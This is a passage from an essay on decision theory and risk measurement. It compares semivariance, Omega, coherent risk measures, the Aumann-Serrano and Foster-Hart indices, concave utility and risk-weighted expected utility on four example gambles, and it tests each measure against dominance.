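The choice of target needs a justification, because a higher target counts small gains as losses. With a target of 10, C's usual payoff of 5 is a shortfall, and C's semivariance rises above A's. That makes sense if 10 is a debt payment and missing it has consequences. If 10 is only what the person hoped for, the semivariance mixes disappointment with harm. At a target of 60, A's semivariance is 2,800, and more than three quarters of it comes from cases in which the person gains 10 or 20.

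A high target can also make the ratios rank options wrongly. The average gain minus the average loss always equals the mean minus the target, so Omega can be written as 1 + (mean − target) / average loss. A larger average loss lowers Omega when the target is below the mean, as it should, but raises it toward 1 when the target is above the mean, because the fraction is then negative. With a target of 10, Omega is 0.33 for A, 0.71 for C and 0.82 for D, so D ranks above A. The Sortino ratio has the same defect, since it is −0.21 for A and −0.06 for D. Caporin, Costola and colleagues question Omega's relevance in *On the (Ab)Use of Omega?*. This reversal is reason enough not to rank options by Omega when their means are below the target.

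Measuring gains and losses from the status quo comes closest to the ordinary meaning of harm, since a loss leaves someone worse off than before. It also doesn't depend on anyone's hopes. Its weakness is that the status quo may not be available for much longer.

The reference point can be **the result of not acting**. A patient whose illness will get worse without treatment can't choose to stay as they are. If no treatment means a loss of 30, a treatment that leaves the patient 20 worse off than today is still 10 better than no treatment. With a loss of 30 as the reference point, A, B and C have no loss side, and D's semivariance falls to 490.

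This comparison is the most relevant one for deciding whether to act, but it depends on a forecast of what happens otherwise, and if that forecast is gloomy enough, almost any loss can stop counting as one. An AI developer who expects a rival to release a similar system anyway has an obvious incentive to make a gloomy forecast. Reporting the semivariance from the status quo as well would ensure that the loss of 20 is still counted.

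The result of inaction may also be uncertain. Suppose doing nothing has an even chance of leading to 0 or −60, which averages −30. A loss of 20 from acting is then worse than doing nothing if inaction would have led to 0, and better if it would have led to −60. To measure the harm caused by acting, the assessor has to know which outcome of inaction goes with each outcome of acting, and a single reference point of −30 omits this information. An assessor who lacks it would do better to treat inaction as another gamble and report its two sides in the same way.

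### Estimating the two sides from data

The payoffs and probabilities of the four gambles are known, but investors have to estimate those of their investments from past returns. One-sided measures are harder to estimate because they use fewer of those returns. If half of 120 monthly returns are above the target, only the other 60 provide information about the size of shortfalls.

Rigamonti (2020), in *Mean-Variance Optimization Is a Good Choice*, compared the errors of two ways to estimate the semivariance about the mean. The first calculates it directly from the returns below the mean. The second calculates the variance from all the returns and halves it, which uses more data but gives a biased answer unless the distribution is symmetric. Rigamonti generated long series by drawing repeatedly from the historical monthly returns of four US stocks, so the true semivariance was known.

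For the roughly symmetric stock, halving the variance was more accurate. For a stock with a skewness of −0.44, the direct method became more accurate only with about 800 months of data, or 67 years. It needed about 300 months for a stock with a skewness of 0.42, and was more accurate at every sample length tested for one with a skewness of 2.79. Positive skew helps because, for a given mean and variance, it puts more of the returns below the target, where the direct method can use them.

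A second test used weekly returns on 28 large US stocks from 1990 to 2016. Rigamonti built portfolios to minimise variance, semivariance or expected shortfall over the previous five or ten years, then measured how they performed. With the five-year record, the portfolio chosen for low variance had a lower downside deviation than the one chosen for low semivariance, and a lower expected shortfall than the one chosen for low expected shortfall. Part of this advantage arose because statisticians have a well-tested way to reduce errors in estimates of how stocks vary together, while the semivariance portfolios relied on an approximation with no equivalent correction.

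These results concern how to reach a goal, and Rigamonti agrees that a rational investor would aim to limit the downside. They also depend on the returns being fairly symmetric. The shortcut works worst when most of the spread is on the gain side. Half of B's variance is 432, but its semivariance is 158.4 about the mean and 40 about 0.

A related defence of the variance, which depends on the type of asset, is that it ranks assets much as measures of downside risk do. In *Volatility* (2026; working paper 2025), Estrada asked why the standard deviation, or volatility, remains so popular despite its faults. He ranked stock indexes for 47 countries and 65 industries by volatility and by seven measures of downside risk. The correlations between the volatility ranking and the downside rankings averaged 0.86, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The correlation was 0.97 for the downside deviation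 below zero, 0.79 for the worst monthly loss and 0.66 for the probability of a loss.

Estrada concludes that people still use volatility because everyone knows it and it is a good stand-in for the downside. However, the average correlation somewhat overstates how closely volatility tracks the downside measures. Estrada calculated value at risk from the mean and standard deviation, assuming a bell-shaped distribution, so its 0.99 correlation with volatility is largely a result of the method. The other six correlations average 0.84. Among the 24 emerging markets, volatility's correlation with the probability of loss was only 0.29 and not statistically significant.

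Each asset in the study was also a portfolio of many stocks, which limits the effect of one company's exceptional year. That effect can be much larger for a single stock. Estrada gives the example of the software company Oracle, whose annual volatility from 1995 to 2004 was 91.7%, mostly because its shares returned 289.8% in 1999. He says he isn't defending volatility as a measure of risk.

Estrada found similar results in an earlier paper, which used 50 national stock markets to test how closely two rules of thumb tracked expected utility. Averaged over 12 utility functions, the correlation was 0.973 for the rule based on mean and variance and 0.979 for the one based on mean and semivariance. The gap was wider for the most risk-averse function, with correlations of 0.759 and 0.825. The choice of measure seldom changes much for diversified portfolios, but it can change the ranking of a single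 venture with a small chance of an enormous gain.

Kidd describes a common mistake in calculating semivariance, dividing the sum of the squared shortfalls by the number of losing periods instead of the total number of periods. Suppose a fund loses 20 in one year out of ten. Its semivariance about 0 is 400 / 10 = 40, but the mistaken method gives 400. If the fund also loses 2 in another year, the correct figure rises to 40.4, but the mistaken one falls to 404 / 2 = 202, making the fund look safer despite the extra loss.

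A more serious difficulty is that semivariance calculated from a good record can understate the risk of loss. Japanese shares rose in every year from 1980 to 1989, so the semivariance of their annual returns about 0 was zero. They then fell 39% in 1990. Monthly returns showed some risk, since 36 months had been negative, but the worst monthly loss was 12%. Kidd reports that Sortino and a colleague, Hal Forsey, later recombined the monthly returns at random to simulate thousands of possible years and found a remote chance of a 42.7% fall. However, their method can't generate a kind of month that never occurred.

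Kidd advises against ignoring gains even when the investor cares only about losses. As Sortino put it, "Just because nothing bad happened doesn't mean you didn't take any risk." A fund may have earned its high returns by taking risks that could produce matching losses later.

The two sides can also predict different things. *Realized Semi(co)variation* (Bollerslev, 2021) reviews research that splits the variation in share prices within each day into the part from rises and the part from falls. For the market as a whole, more variation from falls tends to precede higher volatility, while more variation from rises tends to precede lower volatility, a difference that the total would obscure.

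Upside variance can therefore be a warning sign when the loss side is uncertain, even if it isn't harmful in itself. A fund with ten excellent years and no bad ones may be closer to D than to B, and an assessor who sees only past returns may be unable to tell which. This is partly why the report should include the upper second moment, but adding it to the risk score would penalise B as well.

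## Checking that a better outcome never raises the risk score

Some widely used scores also penalise B for its larger prize, though less visibly. A simple test for this is that a rule for choosing between gambles must never rank one above another that first-order dominates it.

An assessor can test a rule by raising one payoff at a time, leaving the probabilities alone, and checking that the risk score never rises. A few trials can expose a faulty rule, but showing that a rule is sound takes a proof, because a fault may appear only at payoffs nobody tried.

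The test applies to whatever number an institution uses to make its decision. If the institution sets a limit on the risk score, the score itself has to pass. If it weighs the score against the mean, only the combination of the two has to pass.

### How variance fails

The usual way to combine the two is to subtract a multiple of the variance from the mean. With a multiple of 0.025, A scores 8 − 0.025 × 96 = 5.6 and B scores 16 − 0.025 × 864 = −5.6, so the rule ranks A, the dominated gamble, first. It also ranks C, at −0.9, above B.

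The rule goes wrong once A's top payoff rises past about 28.9. The score improves up to that point and then declines, and once the payoff passes 37.8 the score is lower than A's original 5.6. A higher payoff always raises the mean, but it also raises the variance, and the variance grows faster the further the payoff already is above the mean. With a multiple k on the variance, the added penalty exceeds the gain in the mean once the payoff is more than 1/(2k) above the mean, which is 20 here. A smaller k raises this threshold but doesn't remove it.

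The rule even ranks a free lottery ticket below no ticket. A ticket with a 1% chance of winning 100 has a mean of 1 and a variance of 99, so it scores about −1.5, while refusing it scores 0.

Dividing the mean by the standard deviation doesn't help either. If the risk-free return is zero, the Sharpe ratio is 0.82 for A and 0.54 for B. Schreiber (2012), in *Economic Indices of Absolute and Relative Riskiness*, notes that both this ratio and the variance divided by the mean can conflict with dominance.

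### Measuring deviation and measuring risk

Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, proposed four properties that a measure of financial risk should have. They had in mind a number that a regulator or manager could read as the cash someone must add to a position to make it acceptable. A negative number means that the holder could take cash out. A measure is coherent if it has all four properties:

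- Monotonicity: if one position pays at least as much as another in every possible event, its risk is no higher.
- Translation invariance: adding a certain amount of cash lowers the risk by that amount.
- Subadditivity: the risk of two positions held together is no more than the sum of their separate risks.
- Positive homogeneity: doubling a position doubles its risk.

Monotonicity compares gambles event by event, while dominance compares only the chances of each payoff, as with Tarsney's two tickets on one coin. The difference disappears for a measure that depends only on those chances, because moving the same payoffs to different events doesn't change it. An assessor can therefore match the best events of one gamble with the best events of the other, and the dominant gamble then pays at least as much in each.

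Expected shortfall has all four properties. Value at risk is monotonic but not subadditive. For example, suppose two independent loans each have a 4% chance of losing 100 and otherwise no gain or loss. At the 5% level, the value at risk of each loan is 0, but the chance that at least one defaults is 7.84%, so the value at risk of the pair is 100.

The standard deviation is subadditive and doubles when the position doubles, but it lacks the other two properties of a coherent measure. It measures only how far the result may stray from its average. A sure loss of 100 and a sure gain of 100 both have a standard deviation of 0, while on a coherent measure their risks are 100 and −100.

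Asking about deviation can still be useful, because someone drawing up a budget may need to know how wrong the forecast could be, and B's result is harder to forecast than A's. Cillo and Delquié think a risk measure should ignore how good or bad the outcomes are overall, since the mean already covers that and risk should be judged separately from desirability. Their approach works if the decision uses both the mean and deviation and doesn't weight deviation too heavily, but it fails if the decision sets a limit on deviation alone, because B then looks worse than A.

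Regulators use the Swiss Solvency Test to set how much capital insurers in Switzerland must hold. *A Note on the Swiss Solvency Test Risk Measure* gives a simple example in which the test's risk measure violates monotonicity by giving a better outcome a higher risk score. The note also derives a replacement, the largest coherent measure that never exceeds the original.

### How heavily shortfalls can count

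A combined score can safely include deviation if the deviation covers only outcomes below the mean and has a small enough weight. Ogryczak and Ruszczyński (1999), in *From stochastic dominance to mean-risk models*, proved this for the semideviation, the square root of the semivariance about the mean. If the score is the mean minus the semideviation times a weight of at most 1, a dominant gamble never scores lower than the gamble it dominates.

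| Score | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean − 0.025 × variance | 5.6 | −5.6 | −0.9 | −42.4 |
| Mean − standard deviation | −1.8 | −13.4 | −10.9 | −36.9 |
| Mean − semideviation | −0.85 | 3.41 | −1.25 | −26.2 |
| Mean − 3 × semideviation | −18.6 | −21.8 | −19.8 | −94.5 |

Only the third row ranks B first. The semideviation alone would still fail the test, because it rises from 8.85 for A to 12.59 for B.

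A penalty of at most one semideviation is safe because it can't grow by more than the mean does. Suppose a payoff with probability p rises by d. The mean rises by p × d, so no outcome's shortfall below the mean can grow by more than p × d. The semideviation is a kind of average of those shortfalls, so it can't grow by more than that either. From A to B, the mean rises by 8 and the semideviation by only 3.73. Cillo and Delquié give the same intuition for their own measure, that differences between outcomes should never count for more than the outcomes themselves.

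The free lottery ticket shows why the limit can't be higher. Its mean is 1 and its semideviation is 0.995, so it scores just above zero at a multiple of 1 and about −0.09 at a multiple of 1.1. As the chance of winning shrinks, the semideviation approaches the mean, so any multiple above 1 would make the rule reject some free ticket. A and B change places only when the multiple exceeds about 2.14, so an assessor who tried a multiple of 2 on these four gambles would see nothing wrong.

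The guarantee also covers **second-order dominance**, which extends the capped-mean criterion to gambles with different means. One gamble second-order dominates another if its capped mean is never lower and is higher for at least one cap. Everyone who prefers more to less and is averse to risk will prefer the dominant gamble. A second-order dominates C, and C second-order dominates D, so the scores in the third row have to fall in that order. Coherent measures that depend only on the chances of each payoff respect both kinds of dominance, as Föllmer and Weber (2015) explain for a wider class of measures in *The Axiomatic Approach to Risk Measures for Capital Determination*. In the later paper *On consistency of stochastic dominance and mean–semideviation models*, Ogryczak and Ruszczyński (2001) found that the limit of 1 also holds if the score raises the shortfalls to the third power or higher,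 averages them and takes the corresponding root.

The square root matters because subtracting 0.2 times the semivariance itself from the mean puts A and B in the wrong order, with −7.7 for A and −15.7 for B. The semivariance is in squared units, so making every payoff ten times as large multiplies it by 100 but the mean by only 10. As a result, no single multiple is safe at every scale. Ogryczak and Ruszczyński show that a typical portfolio problem has a safe multiple, but warn that it may be very small.

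For symmetric distributions, the same limit of 1 applies to the full standard deviation. For skewed ones, the guaranteed limit is 1 divided by the number of standard deviations by which the best outcome exceeds the mean. B's best outcome is 2.86 standard deviations above its mean and A's is 1.22, so any multiple up to 0.35 is safe for both. For the lottery ticket, the limit is about 0.1. A longer upper tail therefore requires a smaller penalty on the standard deviation to guarantee that a pure improvement never raises the risk score.

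A score based on semideviation can fail to reflect spread among gains. A gamble that pays −20, +9 and +28 with the usual probabilities has the same mean and semideviation as A, because only the loss of 20 is below the mean in both gambles. Ogryczak and Ruszczyński recommend breaking such ties in favour of the smaller standard deviation, which selects A because its variance is 96, compared with 119.2 for the other gamble. Using upside variance only to break ties can't penalise a pure improvement in the gains, because if two different gambles have the same mean, neither can first-order dominate the other.

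An assessor who measures shortfalls from a fixed target doesn't have to limit the multiple. R. B. Porter showed in 1974 that a mean-risk rule using semivariance below a fixed target is consistent with dominance. Ogryczak and Ruszczyński still prefer to measure from the mean, because they think a rule that favors a high expected outcome should count every result that falls short of it. That is a reasonable aim for an investor, but measuring from the mean requires a limit on the multiple.

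### Indices that fall when gains improve

With every approach so far that passes this check, the risk score can stay the same when the best outcomes improve. Two indices go further and give B a lower risk than A.

Aumann and Serrano (2008), in *An Economic Index of Riskiness*, wanted a measure of a gamble's riskiness that didn't depend on who takes it. Their main axiom, duality, requires that if the more risk-averse of two people accepts the riskier of two gambles, the less risk-averse person must accept the less risky one. Under their demanding definition, one person is more risk-averse than another if, whenever the first accepts a gamble at some level of wealth, the second would accept it at any level, but not the other way round. Together with the requirement that doubling a gamble doubles its riskiness, duality determines the index up to a choice of units.

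The riskiness R of a gamble g is the positive number for which the average of e^(−g/R) equals 1. For A the equation is:

0.1 × e^(20/R) + 0.8 × e^(−10/R) + 0.1 × e^(−20/R) = 1

The solution is about 10.4. For people whose willingness to accept a gamble doesn't depend on their wealth, R is 1 divided by the level of risk aversion at which they are indifferent between taking and refusing the gamble. The lower R is, the more cautious such a person can be and still accept the gamble.

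Foster and Hart (2009), in *An Operational Measure of Riskiness*, measured a gamble's riskiness by the wealth below which accepting it becomes risky. This is the R for which the average of log(1 + g/R) over the gamble's outcomes g equals 0. According to their 2007 working paper, a person who may face a long series of gambles is guaranteed to avoid bankruptcy if, and only if, they never accept one whose riskiness exceeds their current wealth.

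| Index | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aumann–Serrano | 10.4 | 10.3 | 13.3 | 136 |
| Foster–Hart | 20.4 | 20.1 | 21.0 | 162 |

Both indices fall slightly when the best outcome improves, rise when the gains are more spread out, and rise sharply when the good and bad ends both move outward. Under Foster and Hart's rule, someone with a wealth of 100 could accept A, B or C but not D.

B's advantage is small because the Aumann–Serrano equation gives little weight to large gains. A's payoff of 20 contributes only about 0.015 to a sum of 1, so replacing it with 100, or even a million, can remove at most that much. C scores worse than A because halving the usual payoff raises the risk score more than tripling the prize lowers it.

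Aumann and Serrano argue that riskiness should depend on how good the outcomes are as well as how widely they spread, since a gamble that is certain to pay more than another can't sensibly be riskier. Cillo and Delquié take the opposite view. Both proposals can satisfy dominance, but Aumann and Serrano's does so within the risk measure, and Cillo and Delquié's only after adding the mean. Aumann and Serrano also distinguish low riskiness from desirability. A gamble with a tenth of A's payoffs is a tenth as risky, but someone who can afford to lose 20 may prefer A because its mean is 8 rather than 0.8.

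The indices require a possible loss and a positive mean, so they can't score an option that is expected to do harm. Riedel and Hellmann (2015), in *The Foster–Hart measure of riskiness for general gambles*, also found that Foster and Hart's equation has no solution for many common continuous distributions, and showed how to extend the definition to them.

### When a large prize offsets a grave loss

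If gains can lower a risk score, a large prize can offset a severe loss. If D's top payoff were 30 instead of 100, its Aumann–Serrano index would rise from 136 to about 612, even though the chance of losing 100 would still be 10%. A limit of 200 on the index would therefore admit D but exclude the version with the smaller prize.

In this index, even an unlimited prize couldn't bring D's riskiness below about 98, because the loss of 100 contributes to the equation however large the prize is. The Foster–Hart value always exceeds the largest possible loss, so no prize could bring D's below 100. Netting average gains against average losses, which gave D the same score as A, has no such lower limit.

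The floor doesn't fully resolve the objection from Herdegen and colleagues that whoever bears the loss may not share in the gain. A person gambling with their own money might reasonably accept a 10% chance of losing 100 for a prize of 100 but not for a prize of 30. The index is useful to that person because it measures how acceptable the whole gamble is to cautious people. But a regulator protecting depositors needs to know how exposed the depositors are to loss.

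The index also doesn't depend on how likely the gamble is to take place. Suppose someone has a 1% chance of playing D and otherwise gets nothing. The chance of losing 100 falls from 10% to 0.1%, but the riskiness is still 136. Aumann and Serrano defend this result by pointing out that anyone who maximises expected utility would accept the diluted gamble exactly when they would accept the original. That is correct for the choice between accepting and refusing, but limiting the index would not limit the probability of harm.

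Monotonicity requires that improving the good outcomes never raises the risk score, but the score doesn't have to fall. The average loss below 0 stays the same when only the gains improve, and it is the safer choice for an institution that limits harm to others.

Expected shortfall can credit gains against losses if the stated worst fraction of cases includes some gains. Take a gamble with a 1% chance of losing 20 and a 99% chance of gaining 10. The worst 10% of cases average a gain of 7, so the expected shortfall is −7. If every payoff were a million times larger, it would be −7 million, which makes the position look safer even though it now has a 1% chance of losing 20 million. Herdegen and colleagues trace the problem to positive homogeneity. If doubling a position doubles its risk, a position that starts with negative risk never becomes unacceptable, however much it is scaled up. The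 average loss below 0 avoids this problem because it is positive whenever a loss is possible and grows with the stakes.

### The case for variance

Variance can fail the test and still be a good guide in practice if the gambles on which it fails are rare. Haim Levy and Harry Markowitz defended variance this way in 1979. They compared the expected utility of mutual funds' returns with an approximation that used only the mean and variance, and found that for many plausible utility functions the two ranked the funds almost identically. Estrada's comparison of national stock markets gave a similar result.

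The approximation replaces the utility function with a parabola that closely matches it near the mean. But the parabola bends downward, so it eventually reaches a peak, and beyond that peak each further gain lowers the approximated utility. The same fault made the score fall as A's top payoff rose.

For some distributions the fault doesn't matter. One bell-shaped distribution can first-order dominate another only if it has the same variance and a higher mean, so subtracting the variance can't reverse their order. For any symmetric distribution, the semivariance about the mean is half the variance, so at a given mean the two measures rank options identically. Cillo and Delquié add that ranking by mean and variance matches expected utility exactly when returns are bell-shaped and the person has the kind of constant risk aversion behind the Aumann–Serrano index.

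Evidence from actual portfolios supports the defence. Ogryczak and Ruszczyński describe a 1972 study by Porter and Jack Gaumnitz of more than 900 portfolios of randomly selected US securities. Comparing the portfolios by mean and variance kept much the same ones as testing them for second-order dominance. The main difference was that the mean-variance comparison kept some portfolios with low means and low variances that the dominance test eliminated. A rule that penalises variance heavily selects those portfolios.

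Diversified portfolios rarely include a payoff like B's. For bell-shaped gambles, the Aumann–Serrano index equals the variance divided by twice the mean. That formula gives 6 for A, 27 for B, about 22 for C and 126 for D. The result is fairly close to the true index for D, which is symmetric except that its usual payoff is slightly above its mean. But the formula makes B look more than four times as risky as A, while B is slightly less risky than A by the true index.

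The size of the outcomes matters as well as their shape. For someone with a wealth of 100 whose utility is the logarithm of their final wealth, A is worth as much as having 107.5 for certain, and the approximation gives 107.6. B is worth 113.1, and the approximation gives 112.3. The approximation correctly ranks B first, even though B is skewed.

The approximation is inaccurate when the prize is much larger than the person's wealth. A free ticket with a 1% chance of winning 1,000 leaves them as well off as having 102.4 for certain, but the approximation gives 73, as if the ticket were a loss of 27. The approximation also overvalues gambles that risk ruin. D has a 10% chance of leaving this person with nothing, and since the logarithm falls without limit as wealth approaches zero, they would refuse D however large its prize. The approximation values D at 99.1, just below the 100 they already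 have.

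## When spread among good outcomes lowers the value of a choice

A rule that respects dominance can't rank gamble B below A, but it can rank C below A, and there is a good argument that it should. C halves A's usual payoff and triples the prize, which leaves the average unchanged. Someone with concave utility loses more from the smaller usual payoff than they gain from the larger prize.

### Concave utility and the four gambles

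The utility function u(x) = 1 − exp(−x/50), where x is the payoff, describes one such person. Raising the payoff from 0 to 10 adds about 0.18 to their utility, while raising it from 50 to 60 adds only 0.07, and their utility never exceeds 1. Expected utilities are hard to interpret, so economists convert them into a certainty equivalent, the guaranteed payoff that the person would value as much as the uncertain one. For A, exp(−x/50) averages 0.871, so the certainty equivalent is −50 × ln 0.871, or about 6.9.

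| Gamble | Mean | Certainty equivalent | Discount for spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 6.9 | 1.1 |
| B | 16 | 10.1 | 5.9 |
| C | 8 | 5.1 | 2.9 |
| D | 8 | −17.1 | 25.1 |

C is worth 1.8 less than A, though its losses are the same. Rothschild and Stiglitz proved that this order holds for any concave utility function, so the function used here affects only the size of the gap. B's discount is five times as large as A's, but its mean is twice as high, and it is worth 3.2 more than A.

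C is worth less than A because its usual payoff is lower. Raising A's prize from 20 to 60 and changing nothing else lifts the certainty equivalent from 6.9 to 9.1. Cutting the usual payoff from 10 to 5 then lowers it to 5.1. The larger prize helps this person, as it does in B, but no prize could make up for the lower usual payoff, because their utility can't exceed 1. With a usual payoff of 5, even an unlimited prize would leave C worth about 6.8, still less than A's 6.9.

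The argument is weaker when the stakes are small compared with the range over which value diminishes. If 50 is replaced with 500 in the formula, the person's utility curve is nearly straight between −20 and 60. The gap between A and C then shrinks from 1.8 to about 0.25, which an assessor could reasonably ignore.

### Risk, or only diminishing value?

The concave utility function may show that C is riskier than A, or only that large gains are worth less than they look. In *Risk and Tradeoffs*, the philosopher Lara Buchak contrasts two people who would both take $50 over a coin flip for $100 or nothing. Alice needs exactly $50 for a bus ticket and has little use for more. Bob gets as much pleasure from the second $50 as from the first, but would rather be sure of $50 than risk getting nothing.

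Expected utility theory can represent Alice and Bob's choice only with a concave utility function, so it has to give them both the same kind of curve. Critics find this odd. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* points out that money could have diminishing value even for someone who loves the thrill of gambling.

Alice doesn't object to spread itself. Converting her payoffs to utilities with the function above gives an average of 0.129 for A and 0.097 for C, so C is worse for her on average. Bob's payoffs need no conversion, so A and C have equal averages for him, and he must be choosing A because its spread is smaller.

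An assessor should account for Alice's preference in the estimate of benefits, by valuing the prize of 60 at less than three times the prize of 20. Her preference is not a reason to raise a score that measures harm.

### Counting the same spread twice

Keeping the two explanations separate also helps avoid the common error of applying a concave utility function and then subtracting a penalty for spread. The expected utility of C is already lower because its gains are spread out, so a further penalty counts the spread twice.

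For small gambles, the discount in the table is roughly the variance divided by 100. The 100 is twice the 50 in the utility function, the constant that sets how sharply the curve bends. An assessor can calculate the certainty equivalent exactly or approximate it by subtracting 0.01 × variance from the mean. Doing both produces the last column below.

| Gamble | Exact certainty equivalent | Mean − 0.01 × variance | Both deductions |
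|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6.9 | 7.0 | 5.9 |
| B | 10.1 | 7.4 | 1.4 |
| C | 5.1 | 4.4 | 1.5 |
| D | −17.1 | −12.2 | −37.3 |

B ranks first under either deduction alone, but third when both are applied, behind two gambles that it dominates. Measuring the spread in units of utility doesn't solve the problem, because expected utility minus one standard deviation of utility is still higher for A (−0.08) than for B (−0.12).

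A second adjustment can be legitimate if it captures something the first left out. Bob might also find that money has diminishing value, giving him two separate reasons to prefer A to C. The assessor then needs to know how they obtained his utility function. It probably leaves out his dislike of spread if they asked him to compare guaranteed outcomes, but it already includes that dislike if they inferred the function from his choices between gambles, assuming that he maximises expected utility.

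### Why the same spread costs less among gains

The approximation in the table undervalues B and C and overvalues D. Variance counts spread equally wherever it occurs, but the exact calculation applies a smaller penalty to spread among high payoffs because the utility curve straightens as payoffs rise (its third derivative is positive).

In 1980 Menezes, Geiss and Tressler isolated this effect by comparing gambles that have the same mean and the same variance. A mirrored pair shows how it works:

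- The first gamble loses 1 with probability 3/4 and gains 3 with probability 1/4.
- The second loses 3 with probability 1/4 and gains 1 with probability 3/4.

Both gambles have a mean of 0 and a variance of 3, so no rule based only on those two numbers can distinguish them. The first gamble can be turned into the second in two steps. Moving half of the total probability from −1 and splitting it equally between −3 and +1 widens the spread at the low end and adds 2 to the variance. Merging the remaining quarter at −1 and the quarter at +3 into +1 then narrows the spread at the high end and removes 2.

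Menezes and colleagues call this kind of change an increase in downside risk. As *Direction and Intensity of Risk Preference at the Third Order* summarises their result, people dislike every such increase if and only if their utility has a positive third derivative, so these people prefer the first gamble. When every payoff is ten times as large, the utility function used above gives certainty equivalents of −2.6 for the first gamble and −3.4 for the second.

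In *Putting Risk in its Proper Place*, Eeckhoudt and Schlesinger (2005) express the same preference without derivatives. Suppose someone has 1 and faces an even chance of losing 2. They must also accept a coin flip that wins or loses 2, but they can choose whether it happens in the case with the loss or the case without it. Adding the flip to the case without the loss gives the first gamble of the mirrored pair, and adding it to the case with the loss gives the second. Economists call a person who prefers the first gamble prudent. The same attitude leads people to save more when their future income is uncertain, since they will bear the uncertainty better if they are richer when it arrives.

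Experiments suggest that this attitude is common but not universal. Schneider and Sutter (2026), in *Risk Preferences and Field Behavior*, treat prudence as an aversion to distributions with a long lower tail. According to a summary by Healthcare Economist (2025), 67% of the study's participants were prudent. To validate their measure, the researchers offered a choice between two lotteries, each with four equally likely payoffs. One paid 30, 70, 100 or 100, and the other paid 50, 50, 80 or 120. These lotteries are also mirror images, each with a mean of 75 and a variance of 825, and a prudent person would choose the second.

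The preference is more specific than a liking for long upper tails. A laboratory study, *Testing for Prudence and Skewness Seeking*, found prudence in individuals and in the group as a whole, but concluded that it "does not boil down to skewness seeking". The difference is small for gambles with only two outcomes because, as *Skewness Preference, Risk Taking and Expected Utility Maximisation* shows, all such gambles can be ranked by skewness in the sense that Menezes and colleagues require. With more outcomes, two gambles can have the same mean and variance without either having more downside risk than the other.

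Prudence can also conflict with people's judgments of risk. The first gamble of the mirrored pair loses money three times as often as the second. The investors surveyed by Holzmeister and colleagues judged risk mainly by the chance of a loss, so they might well have called the first gamble riskier. A prudent person chooses it anyway because its losses are small.

The result supports a lower penalty for upside variance, but not a penalty of zero. With the utility function above, a coin flip that adds or subtracts 10 lowers expected utility about a fifth as much when added to a payoff of 60 as when added to a loss of 20. Someone whose utility is a straight line above 0, as in Fishburn's model, would lose no expected utility from spread confined to gains.

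### Weighting the chances instead of the payoffs

None of this accounts for Bob, who values every dollar equally. Buchak argues that his preference is rational and that expected utility theory is too narrow to represent it. Her alternative, risk-weighted expected utility, starts from the worst outcome and adds the possible improvements one step at a time. Expected utility theory multiplies each improvement by the probability of getting at least that much. Buchak first passes that probability p through a risk function r(p), which the person chooses. For three outcomes in ascending order, the value is:

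u(x₁) + r(chance of at least x₂) × [u(x₂) − u(x₁)] + r(chance of at least x₃) × [u(x₃) − u(x₂)]

If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², an even chance of $100 gets a weight of only a quarter, so the coin flip is worth $25 to someone with linear utility. This person values a gamble at the average of the worse result from two independent plays.

With p squared and linear utility, A is worth −20 + 0.81 × 30 + 0.01 × 10 = 4.4. B is worth 5.2, C is worth 0.8 and D is worth −10. The order is the same as under concave utility, but for a different reason. The worst and best outcomes each have a probability of 0.1, but the worst gets a weight of 0.19 and the best only 0.01. C's best payoff is 40 higher than A's, which therefore adds only 0.4, while its lower usual payoff subtracts 4.

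B still ranks above A because the risk function r must rise with p. Under this restriction, a better chance of a good outcome always makes a gamble more valuable, so the theory respects dominance. However strongly a person dislikes spread among gains, they will never reject an improvement that has no drawback.

Buchak defends the theory by arguing that a person choosing means to an end must make three judgements: how much they want each outcome, how likely each act is to produce it, and how far to trade a secure minimum for a chance of something better. Expected utility theory leaves the first two to the person but requires them to settle the third by considering only the average. Two people could want money equally and agree on all the probabilities, yet disagree about whether a high chance of a moderate sum is the better way to pursue it. Buchak sees no more reason for rationality to require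 one answer to that question than to require particular desires.

Two well-known problems for expected utility support this view. The first is that concave utility can't plausibly explain caution over small sums, as the economist Matthew Rabin showed. If someone would refuse an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110 at every level of wealth, their utility curve must bend so sharply that they would also refuse an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any amount, however large, which hardly anyone would do.

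The other problem is Maurice Allais's paradox. Most people prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Most also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. No utility function allows both preferences, because the first requires 0.11 × u($1 million) to be larger than 0.1 × u($5 million) + 0.01 × u($0), and the second requires it to be smaller. A risk function can allow both, because it can give more weight to an increase in probability from 99% to 100% than to one from 10% to 11%. If the risk function is p squared, those weights are 0.0199 and 0.0021.

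Concave utility and risk weighting also give different results for small stakes. If every payoff in D were a tenth as large, D would be worth about 0.6 under the utility function above, and the person would accept it. Under the risk-weighted rule it would be worth −1, so the person would refuse it, as they would at any other scale.

### How defenders of expected utility reply

One reply is that the outcomes in Allais's problem are incompletely described. Someone who ends up with nothing after turning down a certain $1 million will also feel frustrated, and will feel it much less if they never had better than an 11% chance of winning. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* recommends including such feelings in the outcomes, after which expected utility can fit the usual choices. The reply works for people who mind the frustration, but applying it to anyone else means assuming a feeling they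 don't have in order to save the theory.

The most damaging reply is to accept risk-weighted utility and consider what follows when the rest of a person's life is also uncertain. In *Risk writ large*, Thoma and Weisberg (2017) start from the fact that the theory gives different answers depending on how finely outcomes are described. With p squared as the risk function, a gamble with equal chances of utilities 0, 1 and 2 has a value of 5/9. Merging the two lower outcomes into one, valued at 1/4 by the same rule, lowers the gamble's value to 4/9. Expected utility is the same at every level of detail. Buchak's theory therefore has to apply to complete outcomes, which specify everything the person cares about.

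On that reading, even a guaranteed $1 million has an uncertain outcome, because its owner could still fall ill, lose a lawsuit or have unexpected good luck. Thoma and Weisberg gave $0, $1 million and $5 million utilities of 0, 1 and 2, then replaced each utility with a bell-shaped distribution centered on it, with a standard deviation of 0.2. Before this change, the risk-weighted rule with p squared gave the guaranteed $1 million a value of 1 and the gamble 0.99, matching most people's choice. Afterwards the values were 0.887 and 0.900, so the rule ranked the gamble higher and led to the same choices as expected utility.

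They tried raising p to other powers, from 1 to 10, and found none that restored both of the usual preferences. With a standard deviation of 0.1, powers between 2.05 and almost 2.9 did restore both, but that standard deviation requires near-total confidence that bad luck will never cancel out the benefit of $1 million. They consider even p squared extreme, since it means refusing a bet with an even chance of losing $100 or winning $299.

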